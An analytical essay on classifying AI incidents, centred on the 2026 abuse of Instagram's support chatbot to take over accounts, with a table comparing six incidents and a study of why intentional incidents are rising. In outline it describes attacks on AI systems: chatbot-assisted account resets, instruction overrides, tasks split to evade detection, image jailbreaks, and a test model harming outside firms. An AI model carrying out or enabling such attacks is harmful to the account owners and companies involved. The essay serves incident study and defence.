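In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support feature for its apps. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* quotes the company's claim that the system could prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious changes. By the end of May, hackers were using Instagram's support chatbot to take over accounts, reportedly by asking it to change the email addresses linked to other people's accounts.

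The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora, a senior member of the US Space Force and the Obama White House account among the harmed parties. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that the hacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta put the number of people potentially affected at 20,225. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that this is a maximum, since some of the account resets may have been genuine.

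Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the AI tool had "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code, which did not check whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent the hacker a password-reset link. The hacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

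If this is right, the hackers may not have had to trick the chatbot, because an ordinary request for a reset link would have been enough. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, but it is still at fault under its own explanation. In Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift blames the design of the whole system, complaining that the model "was given privileged actions without privileged access controls." Both explanations lead to the same repair, a check that users can't bypass by talking to the chatbot, and training the chatbot to be more suspicious would have been a poor substitute.

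An investigator would also ask why Meta gave a chatbot this job. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) points to Instagram's poor human support, which could leave the owner of a valuable account waiting weeks to recover it. Meta was also slow to detect the problem, discovering it on 31 May after what *this week in security* describes as months of abuse.

### Six events under three schemes

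Values marked "suggested" in the table come from applying a scheme's definitions to an event, not from the database. The contributing factors are ones an accident investigator might list.

| Event | AI Incident Database roles | MIT entity and intent | Remedy the MIT values suggest | Contributing factors | Remedy the factors suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Developer and deployer: Microsoft. Harmed: Twitter users | AI, unintentional | Build a better-behaved chatbot | Coordinated trolls; learning from strangers; too many tweets to check | Limit what strangers can teach it; screen tweets before posting |
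| One-dollar car | Developers: General Motors, OpenAI, Fullpath. Deployers: General Motors, the dealership, ChatGPT. Harmed: General Motors, the dealership | AI, unintentional | Build a more reliable chatbot | Customer's instruction overrode the dealership's; general-purpose model on a public site | Restrict it to car business; bar it from making offers |
| Spying campaign | Developer: Anthropic. Deployers: the attackers. Harmed: their targets | Human, intentional (suggested) | Ban and pursue the attackers | False identities; attacks split into harmless-looking jobs | Verify security testers; look for patterns across requests |
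| Support chatbot | Developer: Meta. Deployers: Meta, Instagram, hackers. Harmed: account owners | Human, intentional (suggested) | Catch the hackers | No check on the email address; no two-factor authentication; slow detection | Check the address before sending a link |
| Grok images | Developer: xAI. Deployers: X, users. Harmed: people pictured (suggested) | Human, intentional (suggested) | Prosecute users | Weak safeguards; slow response to known jailbreaks | Refuse plain requests; block reported jailbreaks quickly |
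| Mythos 5 | Developer: Anthropic. Deployers: Anthropic, Irregular. Harmed: outside companies (suggested) | AI, unintentional (suggested) | Retrain the model | Open network; misleading prompt; no live monitoring; omitted training exercises | Seal and monitor tests; correct the prompt; restore the exercises |

The roles help a reader work out whom to approach, but not what to ask for. The MIT values suggest a general remedy, either improving the model or acting against a culprit. The contributing factors point to specific repairs, nearly all of which a company could make, even when an outsider is clearly to blame.

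The values for the support chatbot are the least certain in the table. If a coder classified the chatbot case the way the one-dollar car is classified in the database, its values would be "AI" and "Unintentional", and the lesson would change from catching hackers to making the chatbot harder to fool. Someone following either lesson would still not find the missing check on the email address.

Tay, the car and Mythos 5 have the same pair of values but need quite different repairs. An engineer will learn this from the reports, but a policymaker who sees only the totals might conclude that all three companies had the same problem with an unreliable model.

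Listing contributing factors has its own weaknesses, because an investigator with hindsight can always add another and the list depends on what the company has disclosed. Meta identified the missing check in a letter within a week. If it had said only that it had resolved the issue, a coder might well have blamed the chatbot.

The remedies people actually adopt are often different again. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to sort the responses mentioned in news coverage of AI incidents. They started with 9,705 entries from three databases, with one article for each, and classified 6,893. MIT's existing list of measures for reducing AI risk was not enough, so they added four groups:

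- corrections and restrictions
- legal and regulatory action
- financial measures
- avoidance and denial

At least three-quarters of the classified entries in each database included a response in one of these new groups. Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as more than inaction because it can delay information that regulators and courts need, and so prolong the harm. A company can also deny and repair at the same time. In one letter, for example, Meta defended its AI tool, reported switching it off and promised to fix the check. The study covers what articles reported, not whether the measures worked, so it cannot show which way of coding leads to better remedies.

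### Why the intentional share is rising

MIT reports that about half of the incidents in its tracker are coded as intentional. It found that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans rather than AI. These figures are only weak evidence that people are provoking AI systems into failure more often.

The AI Incident Database's copy of the codes from July 2026 has a lower share, 416 of 988 incidents. If the tracker's roughly 1,600 incidents include those 988 with the same codes, about 384 of the other 612 must be intentional to bring the total to half:

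(800 − 416) / (1,600 − 988) ≈ 63%

The incidents missing from the copy therefore seem to be intentional much more often than the rest. This is a rough estimate, because "about half" is a round figure and MIT may have recoded some incidents.

#### Deepfake scams

Fraud probably explains much of this. Making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems in MIT's tracker, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents involving malicious use. Their share of all incidents rose between 2021 and 2025.

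In the July copy, 283 incidents come under malicious use. Suppose that all of them were intentional. Without them, the intentional share would drop by more than half:

(416 − 283) / (988 − 283) ≈ 19%

The true figure would be higher if some of the 283 were coded as unintentional, as NBC's jailbreak of OpenAI's models was.

More scams alone could also raise the intentional share. Suppose a database records 10 deepfake scams in its first year and 90 other incidents, 30 of them intentional, so the intentional share is 40%. If it records 100 scams in a later year and everything else stays the same, the share is 130 out of 190, or 68%. The share of accidents has fallen from 60% to 32%, but there are still 60 of them, so AI has not become any more reliable.

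Most scams that use fake video are not provoked failures, because the software makes what its user asked for. MIT's interactive chart lets readers filter incidents by type of risk and see how intent changes from year to year. Comparing the trend with and without fraud would be a quick check on how much of the rise comes from scams.

#### News selection

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database: somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Small disadvantages at each filter can compound into a large one. If a celebrity deepfake had an 80% chance of passing each filter, it would have a 26% chance of entering the database, while a faulty credit-scoring model with a 50% chance at each filter would have less than a 2% chance.

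Selection bias could explain why intentional harms make up so much of the AI Incident Database, but a constant bias would not by itself explain why their share keeps rising. For that, selection would have to change over time, perhaps because reporters became more interested in deepfakes or contributors set up new search alerts. This is plausible, since 123 named contributors have supplied 84% of the database's submissions, and a few of them could shift its contents by changing what they look for.

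#### One value per incident

Each incident gets only one value for intent, and this matters most for provoked failures. If reporters start to write more about the user and less about the product, a coder may switch from "Unintentional" to "Intentional" even though the events are the same. The totals don't show how often this happens.

The single-value rule is unlikely to be the main reason for the trend. A deepfake scam has an obvious culprit, so the rule does little to distort how it is coded. Fraud probably explains more of the rise than the rule or changes in selection do, and at least some of the growth in fraud is likely to be real.

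### The attacks nobody records

To judge whether a kind of attack is becoming more effective, Mengesha and colleagues estimate both the harm and the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, and compare how fast the two are growing. Incident counts alone cannot show this. For deliberate attacks, exposure is the number of attempts, which is hard to estimate because attackers do not disclose them and victims rarely report the ones that fail.

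Suppose that 100 attacks cause 10 breaches one year, and 1,000 attacks cause 20 the next. The number of breaches has doubled, but the success rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, so defences are getting better. Someone who sees only the number of breaches might conclude that they are getting worse.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to count the large financial firms that suffered data breaches after AI-enabled attacks. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the year to October 2025. Verizon's much larger collection of security incidents had 117 breaches at large financial firms in the first year and 50 in the second, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

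The fall at large firms is probably noise, since the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year. Breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms in the first year and 96% in the second. Attackers do not succeed that often, so large firms most likely deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only after a breach. No source separated the attacks that used AI from the others.

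Mengesha and colleagues therefore labelled the trend "unclassifiable", and did the same for deepfake scams. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using the population that might be exposed instead of the number of people fraudsters targeted. They call this a weak substitute.

AI developers can fill part of the gap because they see attempts that fail. Anthropic had the logs, so it could report the roughly 30 targets of the spying campaign as well as the handful of successes. It also gave Verizon data on 793 users who had broken its rules in this way, and Verizon used the data to study how attackers use AI. But a developer sees only what happens on its own service, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such logs.

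The same gap affects jailbreaks, since the AI Incident Database leaves out attempts that the model refuses.

### Four repairs and their costs

Other schemes already include some form of each change below. Kumar and colleagues' registry records triggers, VERIS allows several actors with separate motives, and the GMF taxonomy separates known faults from potential ones. There seem to be no published figures for how long coders take per field in any scheme, so the times in the table are rough guesses for someone who has already read the reports.

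| Change | Extra time per incident | Evidence most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| List several contributors | 5 minutes | Who supplied or configured each component |
| Record intent for each party | 5 to 10 minutes | What attackers wanted and what the company expected |
| Record how the failure was provoked, and with what effort | 1 minute if nobody provoked it, otherwise 10 | Full transcripts and failed attempts |
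| Add a label for certainty | 1 minute per field | Little, since "unclear" is a valid answer |

Each extra minute per incident adds about 27 hours of work across 1,600 incidents. Ten minutes would add 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which is a serious burden for a database that depends heavily on a few people. Reading the attached reports also takes time, with 34 for the spying campaign and two for the support chatbot.

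Coders could list several contributors to each failure, such as both Microsoft and the trolls for Tay, or both the hackers and the missing check for the support chatbot. They would have to keep the existing field for the main cause to preserve the trend since 2021, because a list gives minor and major contributors equal weight. They would also need a limit, perhaps the but-for test plus a requirement that somebody could have acted differently, because the list could otherwise go on indefinitely.

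**Recording intent for each party** would remove the uncertainty about whose goal the MIT field describes. It is also the hardest of the four to fill in without guessing. Tay's trolls clearly wanted offensive tweets, but some may have wanted to hurt people and others to embarrass Microsoft. A field for motive would encourage the speculation that Atherton and McGregor warn editors against, so coders should enter only whether each party sought the output.

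Coders could record how the failure was provoked by choosing from a short list, such as a plain request, a false identity, a jailbreak, planted instructions or a test. They could also enter whether the system refused at first and roughly how long the attempt took. This is the most useful addition for choosing a remedy. If a plain request is enough, the product probably lacks a basic safeguard. The spying campaign required false identities and purpose-built software, which suggests that the basic safeguard existed and that Anthropic needed better ways to spot a disguised attack.

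Effort is hard to measure from news reports, which usually describe the attempt that worked. Someone may have spent a weekend on failed attempts before posting one screenshot, and only that person and the company may have a record of them. Publishing a method that still works also carries some risk, so the categories should stay broad.

A single certainty label for the whole incident would be too crude. Nobody doubts that hackers took over Instagram accounts, but Meta disputes how they got into the Obama account and gives only a maximum for the number of victims. Labeling each field separately would show which details are disputed or incomplete. The main risk is that busy coders will choose "unclear" for everything, so the people running a scheme should publish how often coders choose it.

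A language model could fill in all four fields for old incidents at little cost, but only if it received enough text. Even when a user attaches a news report, the program that Mengesha and colleagues built reads no more than the first 4,000 characters, so it would miss any provocation described later. More fields would also give human or machine coders more chances to disagree.

Some of that effort would be worthwhile. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, and the interviewees' most common request outside the project's own aims was for more incident data and better ways to filter and sort it. A database could start by recording whether anyone deliberately provoked each failure, with "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the answer. At a minute per incident, coders could cover the whole backlog in less than a working week, and they could save the longer questions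 for the incidents marked "yes".
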